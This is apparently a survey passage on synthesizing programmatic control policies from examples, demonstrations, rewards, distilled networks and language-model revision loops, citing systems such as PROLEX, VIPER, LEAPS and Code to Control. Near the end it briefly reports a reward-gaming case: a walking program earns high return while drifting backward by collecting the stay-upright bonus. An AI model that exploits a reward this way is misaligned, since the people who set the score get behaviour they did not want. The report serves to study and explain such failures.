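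A solver can also find questions to ask the user. Given the program with k = 18, it can look for a second program that also fits the log, together with a situation in which the two programs behave differently, called a distinguishing input. If none exists, every program that fits the log behaves the same way, so no questions remain. Where a complete specification is available, an automatic checker can take the user's place. It looks for a situation in which the proposed program is wrong and adds it to the examples, and the solver tries again. According to slides from the University of Washington, this loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, comes from work that Solar-Lezama and colleagues published in 2006.

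*PLANS* (Dang-Nhu, 2020) used constraint solving to recover policies from videos of a Karel robot and of the shooter game ViZDoom. A neural network inferred from each video the actions taken and the results of tests such as "is the way in front clear?". A solver then searched for a program that would produce those actions from those test results. It started with a low limit on the number of *if* and *while* statements and raised the limit until it found a solution, so it returned the simplest program. The language had no variables, and every call to the solver finished within a few seconds.

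The solver accepts only programs that fit every example, so a mistake in one example can prevent it from finding the right program. In ViZDoom, the network misread at least one item in the 25 videos for over 99% of the test programs. Dang-Nhu therefore discarded the videos that the network was least confident about, one at a time, until some program fitted the rest. This removes doubtful examples, whereas the cost function with λ would keep them and accept some errors. With this filter, PLANS did better than earlier neural systems that needed correct programs for training.

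### Loops and conditions from a demonstration

For a policy without memory, each step of a demonstration is one more example, as in the heating log. A program with loops is harder to recover because the recording doesn't show where one pass through a loop ends and the next begins, or why the demonstrator left some objects alone.

SMARTedit, an early system for text editing, applied version space algebra to this problem. The user performed an edit, such as reformatting one entry in a bibliography, and the system kept all the macros that would have produced the same steps. *A few synthesizers and their algorithms* (Bodik, 2011) reports that the user repeated the demonstration until all the remaining macros would change the file the same way. *Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2003) reports that one or two examples could be enough.

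*Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks* (Patton, Rahmani and colleagues, 2023) describes PROLEX, a system for household and service robots that handles nested loops with conditions inside them. In the main example, a hotel worker shows a robot how to collect dirty sheets. The bed in the first room has one dirty sheet and one clean one, and the second room has two dirty sheets. The worker goes to the first room, opens the laundry bin, puts the dirty sheet in and closes the bin, then does the same in the second room with both sheets. The whole demonstration takes 12 actions.

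PROLEX first reduces the recording to a string of letters by ignoring which particular room, bin or sheet each action involved. Let R stand for going to a room, O for opening a bin, G for grabbing a sheet, P for putting it in the bin and C for closing the bin. The demonstration becomes

```
R O G P C R O G P G P C
```

The system then looks for regular expressions that match this string. A regular expression is a compact description of a set of strings, in which a star means "repeat any number of times" and a question mark means "optional". A simple one that fits is

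```
( R O (G P)* C )*
```

Each star corresponds to a loop and each question mark to an *if*, so PROLEX can translate the expression directly into the outline of a program. This one has a loop over rooms, with a loop over sheets inside it. But it has no *if*, so every way of completing it would also collect the clean sheet in the first room. PROLEX has to move on to a more complicated expression, which leads to this program:

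```
for each room:
    go to the room
    open the bin
    for each bed in the room:
        for each sheet in the room:
            if the sheet is dirty and on the bed:
                grab the sheet
                put it in the bin
    close the bin
```

Nothing in the recorded actions corresponds to the words "bed" and "dirty", so PROLEX has to find them among all the objects and properties in the building. It uses a small language model, BERT, to try likely combinations first, such as pairing laundry bins with dirt rather than colour. It also rejects outlines that can't work before filling in their remaining gaps. For example, an outline that grabs every sheet would grab at least four in these two rooms, but the recording has only three grabs.

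Patton and colleagues tested PROLEX on 40 household tasks in each of three simulated environments, the largest with 1,109 objects. Given a single demonstration, it found a program that fitted the demonstration within two minutes in 80% of the 120 cases. In 81% of those, or about 65% of all cases, the program was equivalent to the intended one. When they switched off the step that finds the outline, PROLEX solved none of the tasks. It solved 19% fewer tasks without the check for hopeless outlines, and 8% fewer without the language model.

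Patton and colleagues wrote the correct program for each task by hand and ran it to produce the demonstration. The demonstrations were therefore cleaner than a hotel worker's would be, with no hesitations, mistakes or changes of order. The results measure how well PROLEX can recover a program from a perfect recording of its execution.

Even a perfectly recorded demonstration may not contain enough information to identify the right program. If the building has only one object of some kind, PROLEX may not infer that the task needs a loop. It can learn a condition only if the demonstration includes objects that meet it and objects that don't. The clean sheet in the first room provided this contrast, as did the entry for the empty house in the neighbour's log. Had all the sheets been dirty, the demonstration would not have shown that dirt mattered. PROLEX did better in environments with more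 objects, where fewer wrong programs happen to act on exactly the right ones.

### Browsing programs or answering questions

Soon after FlashFill appeared in Excel 2013, its users ran into the problem of ambiguity. John Walkenbach, who writes Excel textbooks, warned that most results would be fine but that there could be exceptions nobody would notice without checking carefully. Expert users of a related Microsoft tool for extracting data from text files complained that they couldn't see what it was doing. When Microsoft let them display the program it had generated, one of them admitted to being unable to make sense of it.

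*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of helping users choose between programs that fit the same examples. In the first, users browsed the candidates. The system described the best program in English and offered up to five alternatives for each part, such as a different rule for where a name ends. It could do this because version space algebra stores the alternatives for each part separately. In the second, the system compared the best program with up to ten alternatives, found the first place in the user's file where they disagreed, and asked the user which text to highlight. In a list of authors, for instance, it asked whether to select "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". The system then used each answer as a new example.

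In the study, 29 participants each extracted data from three files: a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a biology experiment. They used a different interface for each file: a basic version, one with browsing and one with questions. Mayer and colleagues counted errors at 31 places in the files where they knew mistakes were likely.

Participants made fewer errors with questions than with the basic interface (p = 0.01), and took no longer. They also made fewer errors with browsing, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Errors did not differ significantly between browsing and questions, but participants clearly preferred the questions, rating them 5.4 out of 7 for usefulness, against 4.2 for browsing. When the features were available, 27 participants used the questions, but only 13 opened the program viewer, and 9 of those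 13 did not report using the alternatives. Mayer and colleagues suggest that browsing may have reduced errors simply because people looked at the screen for longer.

This is encouraging evidence for asking questions, but only one of the 29 participants had no programming experience, so we can learn little from it about non-programmers. More than 50 other people quit the study before the end, and those who stayed may have been the ones who found the tool easiest. If experienced programmers preferred answering questions to reading a description of the program, people who can't code may well do the same, but the study didn't test this.

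The questions also did not make participants more willing to trust the program on other files. That seems reasonable, since every question came from the file in front of them. In a spreadsheet, the user can often see every input the program will have to handle. The neighbour's controller also has to handle next winter's conditions, so questions drawn only from her log would not be enough.

### Choosing more informative questions

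Two papers from 2026 try to learn more from each answer a user gives. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a system that replaces requests for examples with multiple-choice questions about what the program should do. In the paper's illustration, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She gives one example, in which hers is also the only smiling face, the only blonde one and the one furthest to the left. So the system can't tell whether to exempt Alice, smiling people, blonde people or whoever is furthest left. It could ask her to label a crowded photo, but this would be tedious and she might make a mistake.

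Socrates instead describes an imaginary photo that includes Alice, who is blonde and smiling but not on the left. Person X is smiling and furthest to the left, but not blonde. Person Y is blonde, but neither smiling nor on the left. The system asks who should stay unblurred: only Alice, Alice and X, Alice and Y, or none of these combinations. Each of the four programs gives a different answer.

Barnaby and colleagues measure a question by the share of candidates that it is certain to remove, whatever the user answers:

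```
power = 1 − (candidates left by the least helpful answer) / (all candidates)
```

For these four programs the power is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. A question with only two possible answers has a power of at most 0.5, which the neighbour's question about 19 degrees reaches. The question about 18 degrees has a power of 0.25. Socrates subtracts a penalty for complicated wording, because even a question that splits the candidates perfectly is no use if the user misreads it. One wrong answer removes the right program, and later questions can't bring it back.

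In tests on tables, structured data, image editing and image search, Socrates identified the intended program every time, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of the tasks. Users also answered its questions 38% more accurately. But the method starts from a finite list of candidate programs, so if the intended program isn't on the list, it will select a different one.

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, work with Python, a general-purpose language with too many candidate programs to list. A language model proposes programs, and its probabilities serve as the prior. Because no method can decide in general whether two Python programs always behave alike, the system counts two programs as equivalent if they agree on a fixed random sample of inputs. It then chooses the input from this sample whose answer is expected to give the most information,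 and stops once one behaviour has more than half of the total probability.

They also prove a limit on the number of questions. Let p be the probability that the prior gives to the right behaviour once the starting examples are in, and let γ be the number of bits that every answer is certain to supply. If p is at most one half, the number of questions T satisfies

```
T ≤ ⌊ (1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p)) ⌋ + 1
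```

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For the neighbour's four equally likely thresholds, p = 1/4 and γ = 1, so the limit is two questions, exactly as many as she needed. A more surprising behaviour takes longer to identify, but only slowly: with answers worth one bit each, halving p adds one question.

On CodeARC, a collection of Python synthesis problems, the method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model that chose its own questions, and it used up to 10.5 fewer examples. Chan and Cotterell found that its accuracy was limited because the language model's probabilities don't match how often each program turns out to be right.

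The heating controller shows how an inaccurate prior can cause errors. Suppose the system assigns a 10% probability to the neighbour wanting frost protection, whichever threshold they prefer. It first asks about an occupied house at 19 and 20 degrees, because those questions are the most informative. The answers settle the threshold, and the simple rule without frost protection now has a probability of 90%, so the system stops before asking about an empty house at 3 degrees. With the same questions, it will be wrong for one household in ten if the 10% is accurate, but for one in two if half of all households want frost protection.

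## How is a program found from a reward or from a trained network?

An example gives the right action for one situation, but a reward only scores how well the learner did, usually over a whole rollout, so the learner has to work out which of its actions led to the score. Neural networks can be trained from such a score through many small adjustments, but this rarely works on program text. Many systems therefore train a network first and then search for a program that imitates it, which is called distillation.

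### Why a reward gives so little guidance

Suppose the heating controller has no log, only a score each evening, which is one point for every hour the resident was comfortable minus the cost of the gas. You can't tell from a score of 3 which of the evening's decisions were good. A neural network can still improve, because its output is usually a probability of heating, and a tiny change in one weight slightly changes that probability and therefore the average score. Training estimates the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to raise the score.

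Program text has no such directions. Changing "<" to ">" in the resident's rule makes it heat the house only when the house is already warm, and there is no halfway version to try. Adjusting the number k has a similar problem. If the thermometer reads whole degrees, raising k from 19.2 to 19.8 changes nothing, while raising it to 20.2 changes every decision at 20 degrees. The score stays flat and then jumps, so its slope doesn't show which way to move k. Some languages avoid this by replacing sharp tests with gradual ones. But Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) note in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* that languages with loops and memory often have many such jumps, so a learner has to try whole programs and compare them.

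### Imitating a trained driver

Verma and colleagues found their racing programs with a method called Neurally Directed Program Search. It first trains a neural network to drive, using the reward in the usual way. The network can then supply a target action for any situation. This turns the problem back into synthesis from examples, with as many examples as the search needs. The search looks for a program P that stays close to the network N:

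```
distance(P) = sum over recorded situations h of | P(h) − N(h) |
```

Distance is easier to optimize than reward. An edit that improves the steering on one bend reduces the distance immediately, but it may not improve the reward for the lap if the car still crashes two bends later.

The method first records a lap driven by the network. It builds a pool of programs that roughly imitate the recording, tries them on the track and starts from the one with the highest reward. Then it repeats two steps. First, the current program drives a lap, and the method adds the situations from that lap to its examples, each paired with the action the network would have taken. Second, the method tries programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, fits the numbers in each, and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

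The program has to drive because its mistakes take it to places the network never goes. If it steers slightly differently from the network, it may end up pointing at a wall, and a recording of the network's lap contains no example of how to recover. When Verma and colleagues used only the network's laps, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap on either track.

Imitating the network also cut the lap time on the easier track to 1:01, from 2:07 for a program found by reward alone. The learned structure mattered much less. The search could nest up to five *if* statements, but a program with none was only 0.04 seconds slower on the easier track and about six seconds slower on the harder one. Most of the driving skill came from the PID controllers in the hand-written template, once their numbers fitted the network's behaviour.

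The programs improved on the network in some ways. On the easier track, their steering varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.13 against the network's 0.60. When Verma and colleagues made the two sensors that the programs rely on most fail half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network drove 21. The restricted language seems to have kept the programs from copying some of the network's faults.

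### Weighting the states where mistakes are costly

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) distils networks into decision trees with a method called VIPER. VIPER too collects the network's choices in the states that the imitator visits. Its main addition is to give more weight to states where a mistake matters more. In Pong, a video game where the player moves a paddle to return a ball, most choices hardly matter while the ball is far away, but one wrong move can lose the point when it is about to arrive. A tree that treats all mistakes alike uses many of its branches on states where a mistake would do no harm.

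VIPER measures the harm with two quantities that reinforcement learning often estimates anyway. V(s) is the total future reward from state s if the network makes every choice. Q(s, a) is the total if the next action is a and the network makes every choice after that. The weight of a state is

```
weight(s) = V(s) − (lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a)
```

Suppose V is 10 in two states. The worst action lowers the total to 9.9 in the first state and to 2 in the second. The weights are 0.1 and 8, so VIPER samples the second state 80 times as often when it fits the next tree.

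An exact formula supports this approach. If "reward lost" is the network's average total reward minus the tree's, then

```
reward lost = average over the tree's rollouts of the sum of
              V(s) − Q(s, the tree's action) over the states visited
```

The sum covers the states the tree reaches, so VIPER has to run the tree to find them. Each mistake adds the amount of reward it loses, so a harmless one adds nothing. A term can be negative if the network plays badly in some states, so a tree can score higher than the network it imitates. VIPER uses the worst action in its weights because they have to be set before the new tree's mistakes are known.

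The weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER reached the perfect Pong score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes (tests and final actions together). DAgger, an older imitation method that treats all mistakes alike, needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

### What could be proved about the trees

Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees because a computer can check them quickly. Each final action in a tree applies to a fixed range of each reading, so a computer can find the smallest change in the readings that would alter the action through a series of simple calculations. This took less than three seconds for the Pong tree in each of five game states. On a comparable network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds in four of those states and hadn't finished after an hour in the fifth. The check shows how well the tree tolerates small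 sensor errors in those five states, but not whether the tree wins at Pong.

Bastani and colleagues could prove more for a simplified version of Pong, in which the opponent is a plain wall and the ball's motion follows known equations. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that got a perfect score in test games. A constraint solver called Z3 then found a starting position from which the tree would lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The researchers traced the fault to a group of states where the tree took a clearly poor action, and added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses, provided that the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum. Making the paddle slightly longer also removed the fault.

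The results for cart-pole, where a controller moves a cart to balance a pole on top of it, come with more conditions. A tree with one test and two actions got a perfect score. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with a simplified model of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that the pole settles upright, but this was false for both the tree and the network, because the reward required only that the pole not fall. They could prove a tree stable for small disturbances only after distilling it from a controller built with classical control theory.

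Trees for harder tasks can be far larger. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through such deep trees themselves, even though a computer can always list the tests behind an action.

### LEAPS: searching with the reward alone

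Distillation needs a network that already performs the task well, and VIPER's trees have no loops. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, by Dweep Trivedi and colleagues, presents LEAPS, which writes Karel programs with loops and needs no trained network to imitate or hand-written template. LEAPS represents each program as a list of numbers and aims for a small change in the numbers to make a small change in behaviour.

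1. LEAPS generates 50,000 different programs at random from the Karel grammar, without any task in mind. They average about 18 symbols and are at most 44 long. It uses 35,000 of them for training and runs each from ten random situations.
2. It trains one network to turn a program into a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding, and a second network to turn the embedding back into a program. Training favours embeddings that preserve the program's text. It also favours decoded programs that take the same actions as the original, and embeddings from which a third network can reproduce those actions. The last two conditions are there because different texts can behave identically. "Repeat twice: move" and "move, move" should have similar embeddings.
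3. For a new task, LEAPS draws a batch of embeddings at random, decodes each into a program, runs it and records its reward. It averages the embeddings that scored best and draws the next batch from around that average. This is the cross-entropy method, and it continues until the search settles or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Only the third step has to be repeated for each task. The result is an ordinary Karel program, which runs without the networks or the embedding.

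Trivedi and colleagues tested LEAPS on six tasks. In StairClimber and Maze, the robot has to reach a marker. In TopOff, it adds a marker to each marked cell in the bottom row, and in FourCorner, it puts one in every corner. In Harvester, it collects a marker from every cell, and in CleanHouse, it collects markers scattered along the walls of a house. The highest possible score is 1, and the table shows averages over five runs.

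| Task | LEAPS | Network, whole grid | Network, local tests | VIPER tree | LEAPS program at 100 by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | not tested |

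LEAPS had or tied for the best score on every task except Harvester, where the network that saw the whole grid scored twice as high. Its score of 0.18 on CleanHouse was still a failure, though no other method scored higher. The most striking result was that its StairClimber and Maze programs scored perfectly on the enlarged grids, because LEAPS had found them on grids 12 and 8 cells wide. Rajabpour and colleagues later showed that networks with suitable inputs can also generalize to large grids.

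The programs help to explain the weaker scores. Trivedi and colleagues wrote a solution to Harvester by hand and found it longer and more complicated than most of the random programs, so the embedding had few examples like it. LEAPS's best program for the task was a plain list of actions without loops. Its best TopOff program repeated the same topping-up routine three times, because the bottom row contained three markers on average. That plan is reasonable for a short row but not for a row of about a hundred cells. One FourCorner program, which scored 0.25, turned right more than twenty times in succession. Anyone who knows that four right turns make a full circle can see that most of these turns are pointless. People later corrected the program by hand in an editing experiment.

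### Is the embedding necessary?

Carvalho and colleagues compared LEAPS with hill climbing, a much simpler search on the program text itself. Hill climbing starts with a random program and makes up to 250 variants, each by replacing a randomly chosen piece with a newly generated one. If a variant earns more reward, the search moves to it and repeats the process. If none does, the search restarts with a new random program. With a limit of a million programs, this method scored 1.00 on all six tasks.

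A different search through a LEAPS-style embedding also scored 1.00 on all six. LEAPS's low scores on CleanHouse and Harvester therefore came mainly from its search, since both the Karel language and this kind of embedding contain programs that solve the tasks. On four harder tasks, hill climbing matched or beat every method that used an embedding. In DoorKey, one of these tasks, the robot gets half the reward for picking up a marker that opens a second room and the other half for reaching a goal there. The methods that used embeddings all stopped at 0.50. A program that has earned the first half earns nothing more until it also reaches the goal, and a single small change will rarely achieve that. Hill climbing averaged 0.84, though only a small share of its starting programs led to more than 0.50.

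Carvalho and colleagues also found that random edits to a program's text changed its behaviour about as much as comparable steps in the embedding did. So searching the text directly may still work if the search can test enough variants, even though behaviour changes too abruptly to use a gradient.

The number of tests is the main obstacle to using such methods outside a simulator. Testing a million programs from 16 starting situations each takes up to 16 million rollouts. If one rollout of the heating controller takes an evening, that is about 44,000 years. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number by starting from programs written by a language model. Distillation usually needs a simulator as well, because the network has to learn the task before a program can imitate it.

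### Explaining a network or replacing it

A distilled program seldom matches its network on every input. It is only an approximate explanation of what the network does if the network is still in control. If the program replaces the network, it defines the behaviour, and a difference from the network is a fault only if it makes the result worse.

The fault in the simplified Pong game shows why this matters. Distillation introduced the fault; the original network did not have it, although Bastani and colleagues couldn't rule out other faults in the network. The tree was playing the game, so the fault was real and adding a test to the tree repaired it. If the network had still been playing, the solver's finding would have been a false alarm and the edit would have changed nothing in the game. Similarly, a resident whose heating runs on a network could change k from 19 to 20 in an explanatory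 program and find the house no warmer.

An explanation can also be wrong often enough to mislead. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that reroutes power through an electricity grid into a tree with 199 nodes. The tree agreed with the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, so an operator who used it to predict the network would be wrong more than a fifth of the time. A collection of 100 trees with about 190,000 nodes in total agreed in only 63.3%.

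Even a decision tree that agrees with its network much more often can still make different choices. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studied networks that steer groups of five to seven simulated drones. The trees matched the networks on 97.9% of choices. If a flight lasts 200 steps and the mismatches are spread evenly, each tree still differs from its network about four times per flight. A verifier calculated a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees, below the limit of 1%. When Farooq and Iqbal simulated the original networks, the networks' safety figures differed from the trees' by less than 0.6 percentage points. That is reassuring, but the evidence about the networks comes from these simulations rather than the verifier. The trees are also hard to use as explanations because each contains about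 1,800 tests.

When the program replaces the network, the reward it earns matters more than how closely it agrees with the network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares decision trees with their networks on ten standard tasks. The tree nearly matched its network on cart-pole (488 points against 500), fell well short on half-cheetah (5,023 against 8,898), and scored higher on LunarLander (233 against 149). The half-cheetah gap may come partly from a limit on tree size, since VIPER's much larger tree reached 96% of its own network's score.

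Policies with equal scores can still behave differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a cart-pole tree that succeeded in all 50 test runs of 1,000 steps. The network had held the pole almost upright, but the tree let it swing about 29 degrees to each side. The success rate doesn't show this difference, which would matter to someone balancing a real load.

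A closer copy isn't always a better program. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) distils a network that swings a pendulum upright and balances it. After four rounds, the search found this program:

```
torque = sin(angle) × cos(exp(sign(speed + exp(cos(angle))² − 1)))
```

The sign function gives 1 or −1 except at exactly zero, so the second factor switches between about −0.91 and 0.93. By round 56, the search had found a program of 121 symbols that resembled the network more closely, but it performed only slightly better and was much harder to read.

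A program that replaces a network can also be edited to outperform it. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distils networks into ordered lists of rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. The system then edits the rules and keeps only the edits that raise the total reward. On a task with two rooms, a key and a door, the edited rules achieved the best possible reward in all 15 runs. When Garrido-Merchán cut the network's training short, the edited rules outscored the network in all 15 runs.

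The task was small enough to calculate exactly how much each disagreement cost. A standard bound on the reward lost uses only the share ε of states where the program and the network disagree:

```
reward lost ≤ 2 × R × ε / (1 − γ)²
```

Here R is the largest reward possible in one step, and γ, which was 0.99, makes each future step count 1% less than the one before. This bound is useful only if the two policies disagree in fewer than 1% of states, because no two policies can differ by more than 2R/(1 − γ) in total discounted reward. Garrido-Merchán's own bound adds up the reward actually lost through the disagreements, much as VIPER's formula does, and was typically about 13,700 times tighter.

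These gains depended on the task. The rules refer to things like keys and doors, but cart-pole has only four numbers as input. On cart-pole, the rules scored below VIPER's trees in all 15 runs.

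## What do language models change?

Random edits to a program mostly make it worse, which is why Carvalho and colleagues allowed their search a million programs per task. A language model has learned from code that people wrote, so more of its edits are sensible, and on some tasks twenty programs are enough. It can also write in an ordinary language such as Python, so nobody has to design a special one. The small heating language couldn't express the resident's "off after eleven" rule, but a model can write it in Python once the controller has a clock. The drawback is that many more programs fit the same examples than when the language allowed only 42 policies.

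### Write, run, revise

Researchers have used language models to write robot policies since Code as Policies (Liang et al., 2022). The system turned a written command into a program built from ready-made functions for perception and movement. A person supplied the goal and the functions, and the system did not learn from rewards.

In newer systems, the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the model revises it in a loop, using the score and a record of what happened. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) applies this loop to six Atari games. The model receives a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and speeds, and writes a Python function that returns an action. It revises the function after each game, and a run consists of 20 games. Each revision starts from the latest program, but the system also stores the best one so far. The finished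 program plays without the language model.

In Pong, one early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped within 8 pixels of it. It scored −8, and the record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The model then wrote a program that works like this:

```
target = ball's height + 5 × ball's vertical speed
if the paddle is more than 4 pixels above the target: move down
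if the paddle is more than 4 pixels below the target: move up
otherwise: stay
```

This version scored +18 in the next game, where the maximum is 21. The model had some help, because the instructions for every game told it to use objects' velocities to predict where they were going, and to act on that. It still had to work out that this program made no such prediction, and how far ahead to look.

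Two rival methods, WorldCoder and PoE-World, have a language model write a simulation of the game and then plan moves with it. They scored −19 and −17 on Pong. ReAct, which asks the model for every action, also scored −17. A run of Code to Control on each of the six games took 120 model calls and 487,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) in total. Neural networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did better than Code to Control on Pong, Breakout and Freeway after 20 million steps of play, but worse on the other three games. Code to Control took 25,312 steps to find its Pong program. All these scores are for the best single game in a run, so they may overstate how well a program usually plays.

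Revisions often made a program worse. Of the 360 games in the experiment, 72% scored below the best program found earlier in the same run, and 28% scored more than a quarter lower than the previous game. The best program was typically the fifth of the 20 in a run. Every program ran without an error, so a check for broken code would not have caught the drops in score. This is a reason to keep the old version of a working policy when asking a language model to improve it, and to test the new version against the old, as the *Kintsugi* system does with its rules.

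### One attempt, many attempts and evolution

How much does the loop add to a model's first attempt? Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, provide a comparison on 28 simulated robot environments, with tasks such as packing parts onto a rack and sweeping cubes into a drawer. For each environment, every method wrote five programs, and each program faced 100 new arrangements of the objects. A coding agent here is a language model that can write files, run its own experiments and decide what to try next. The table shows average success with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5:

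| Method | Can read the simulator's code | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | yes | 7% |
| Revision after fixed error reports | yes | 28% |
| Coding agent | no | 74% |
| Coding agent | yes | 84% |

The agents used their freedom to collect evidence. One needed an accurate model of the robot's arm but could not see the position of the hand. It had the robot hold a cube, moved the arm and used the cube's recorded positions to correct the model, which cut the average error from 38.9 to 1.8 millimetres. Another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, added a fallback to its program so that the robot fetches a block from a distant table if it fails to grasp the nearby one. The success rate rose from 15% to 56%, and the new version still solved every case that the old one had solved.

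Merler and colleagues switched off the model's extended reasoning for the first two rows, so the methods are not perfectly comparable. Still, the gap between 28% and 84% with the same model, $20 spending limit and access to the code suggests that running experiments matters a great deal. The agents also beat conventional planners that engineers had equipped by hand. On the 16 environments that had such a planner, the planners solved 47% of cases, Opus 5's programs solved 82% and GPT-6 Astra's solved 95%.

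More testing helps only if the tests include cases that expose the mistake. When the robot had to sort cubes into bins in one environment, Astra's programs assigned the cubes by their order in the simulator's list. This worked with four cubes but failed every time with twenty. It is the same kind of error as the spreadsheet program that counted slashes instead of looking for the word "pictures".

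Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs instead of revising a single one. The model is given some of the better programs and writes variants or combinations of them, and the search discards the weakest. FunSearch, which produced the maze program in Rajabpour and colleagues' comparison, works this way. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* introduced it for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three such methods on LunarLander, where a program has to land a spacecraft on a pad. With about 45 model calls per method, FunSearch's programs landed successfully 22% of the time and EoH's 16%. EvoEngineer, which also gave the model statistics on each flight, descriptions of the failures and hints about the task, reached 40%.

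With 200 calls, EvoEngineer's best program succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a network trained with PPO. The network earned a higher average reward, 214 compared with 144. Guo and colleagues scored programs over ten landings, and if the success rates come from tests of that size, the difference between 70% and 60% is a single landing. Evolved code therefore looks competitive on this task, but not clearly better.

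In a real house, testing 200 heating programs for ten evenings each would still take five and a half years, whereas testing 20 revisions for one evening each would take less than three weeks. *BRAPO* (2026) addresses searches in which each test takes a lot of time or other resources. Its system forms and tests hypotheses about why programs do well, so that it can choose more carefully which program to run next.

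### Leaving the numbers to an optimiser

A language model may correctly include a temperature threshold in a program that controls a house, but lack the information that this resident prefers 19 degrees. Some systems therefore have the model write only the program's structure and leave the numbers to an optimiser, a routine that adjusts numbers to improve a score.

Ahmed and colleagues did this for simulated robots that walk, run or swim. The model writes 14 terms that might be useful, such as the tilt of the body, its forward speed and a repeating clock signal. The command to each joint is then a weighted sum:

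```
command = w₁ × term₁ + w₂ × term₂ + … + w₁₄ × term₁₄
```

The language model writes six sets of terms for each robot. An optimiser fits the weights for each set by trying small random changes and moving towards those that earn more reward, and the system keeps the set that does best after fitting. The best half-cheetah controller ran 212 metres in 1,000 steps. Its 14 terms are easy to read, but it also has 84 fitted weights, one for each term at each of the robot's six joints. The controller is far smaller than VIPER's tree of 9,757 nodes for a half-cheetah, but someone who wants the robot to lift its front leg higher still has no obvious number to change.

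Ahmed and colleagues found three programs for the normal version of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, and then altered the game. All three programs survived stronger gravity, added drag and narrower gaps without being changed. In five other cases a program failed, and refitting its numbers with an optimiser restored full survival in three of them. Refitting did not work for reversed gravity, because the program then needs different rules.

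*Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines fitting with revision. A language model wrote the structure of a driving program, and an optimiser fitted its numbers to one recording of a person driving a simulated racing car. The program then drove the car. The model also wrote small tests of what the program should do. One test checked whether the car steered back towards the centre after leaving the track, which it did in only 14.9% of those moments. The model then added a rule that strengthens the steering when the car is off the track, and the optimiser fitted the numbers again.

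The revised program scored 882, against 767 for the first structure and 871 for the person. Reaching that score took nine model calls and four practice drives. An evolutionary method called MLES needed 2,016 calls and 8,064 drives to reach 847, and scored 240 when Zhu and colleagues limited it to 16 calls. MLES did not have the recorded demonstration, which explains part of the difference in calls and drives. In InterPReT, and in a system that learns from narrated demonstrations, people also guide the model with words.

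A score can also steer the whole process towards the wrong behaviour. One of Ahmed and colleagues' programs for making a simulated human body walk earned a return of 473, although the body typically ended up 44 centimetres behind its starting point. The program still earned the bonus that the reward included for every moment the body stayed up.

### Programs that predict people and animals

A program that predicts when the resident will turn on the heating could also run the heating. Psychologists and neuroscientists write predictive programs to describe how people and animals make choices, and they have begun to use language models to search for them. They want to understand the person or animal, so a program that predicts well is of limited use to them if nobody can follow it.

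*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) adapted FunSearch to find programs that predict a subject's choices. The data came from three species doing a task in which the subject repeatedly chooses between options and receives rewards. For each species, the search found programs that predicted the choices better than the best models written by scientists. An early version of the work, *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), used only rats, and a simple neural network still predicted their choices better than any of the programs.

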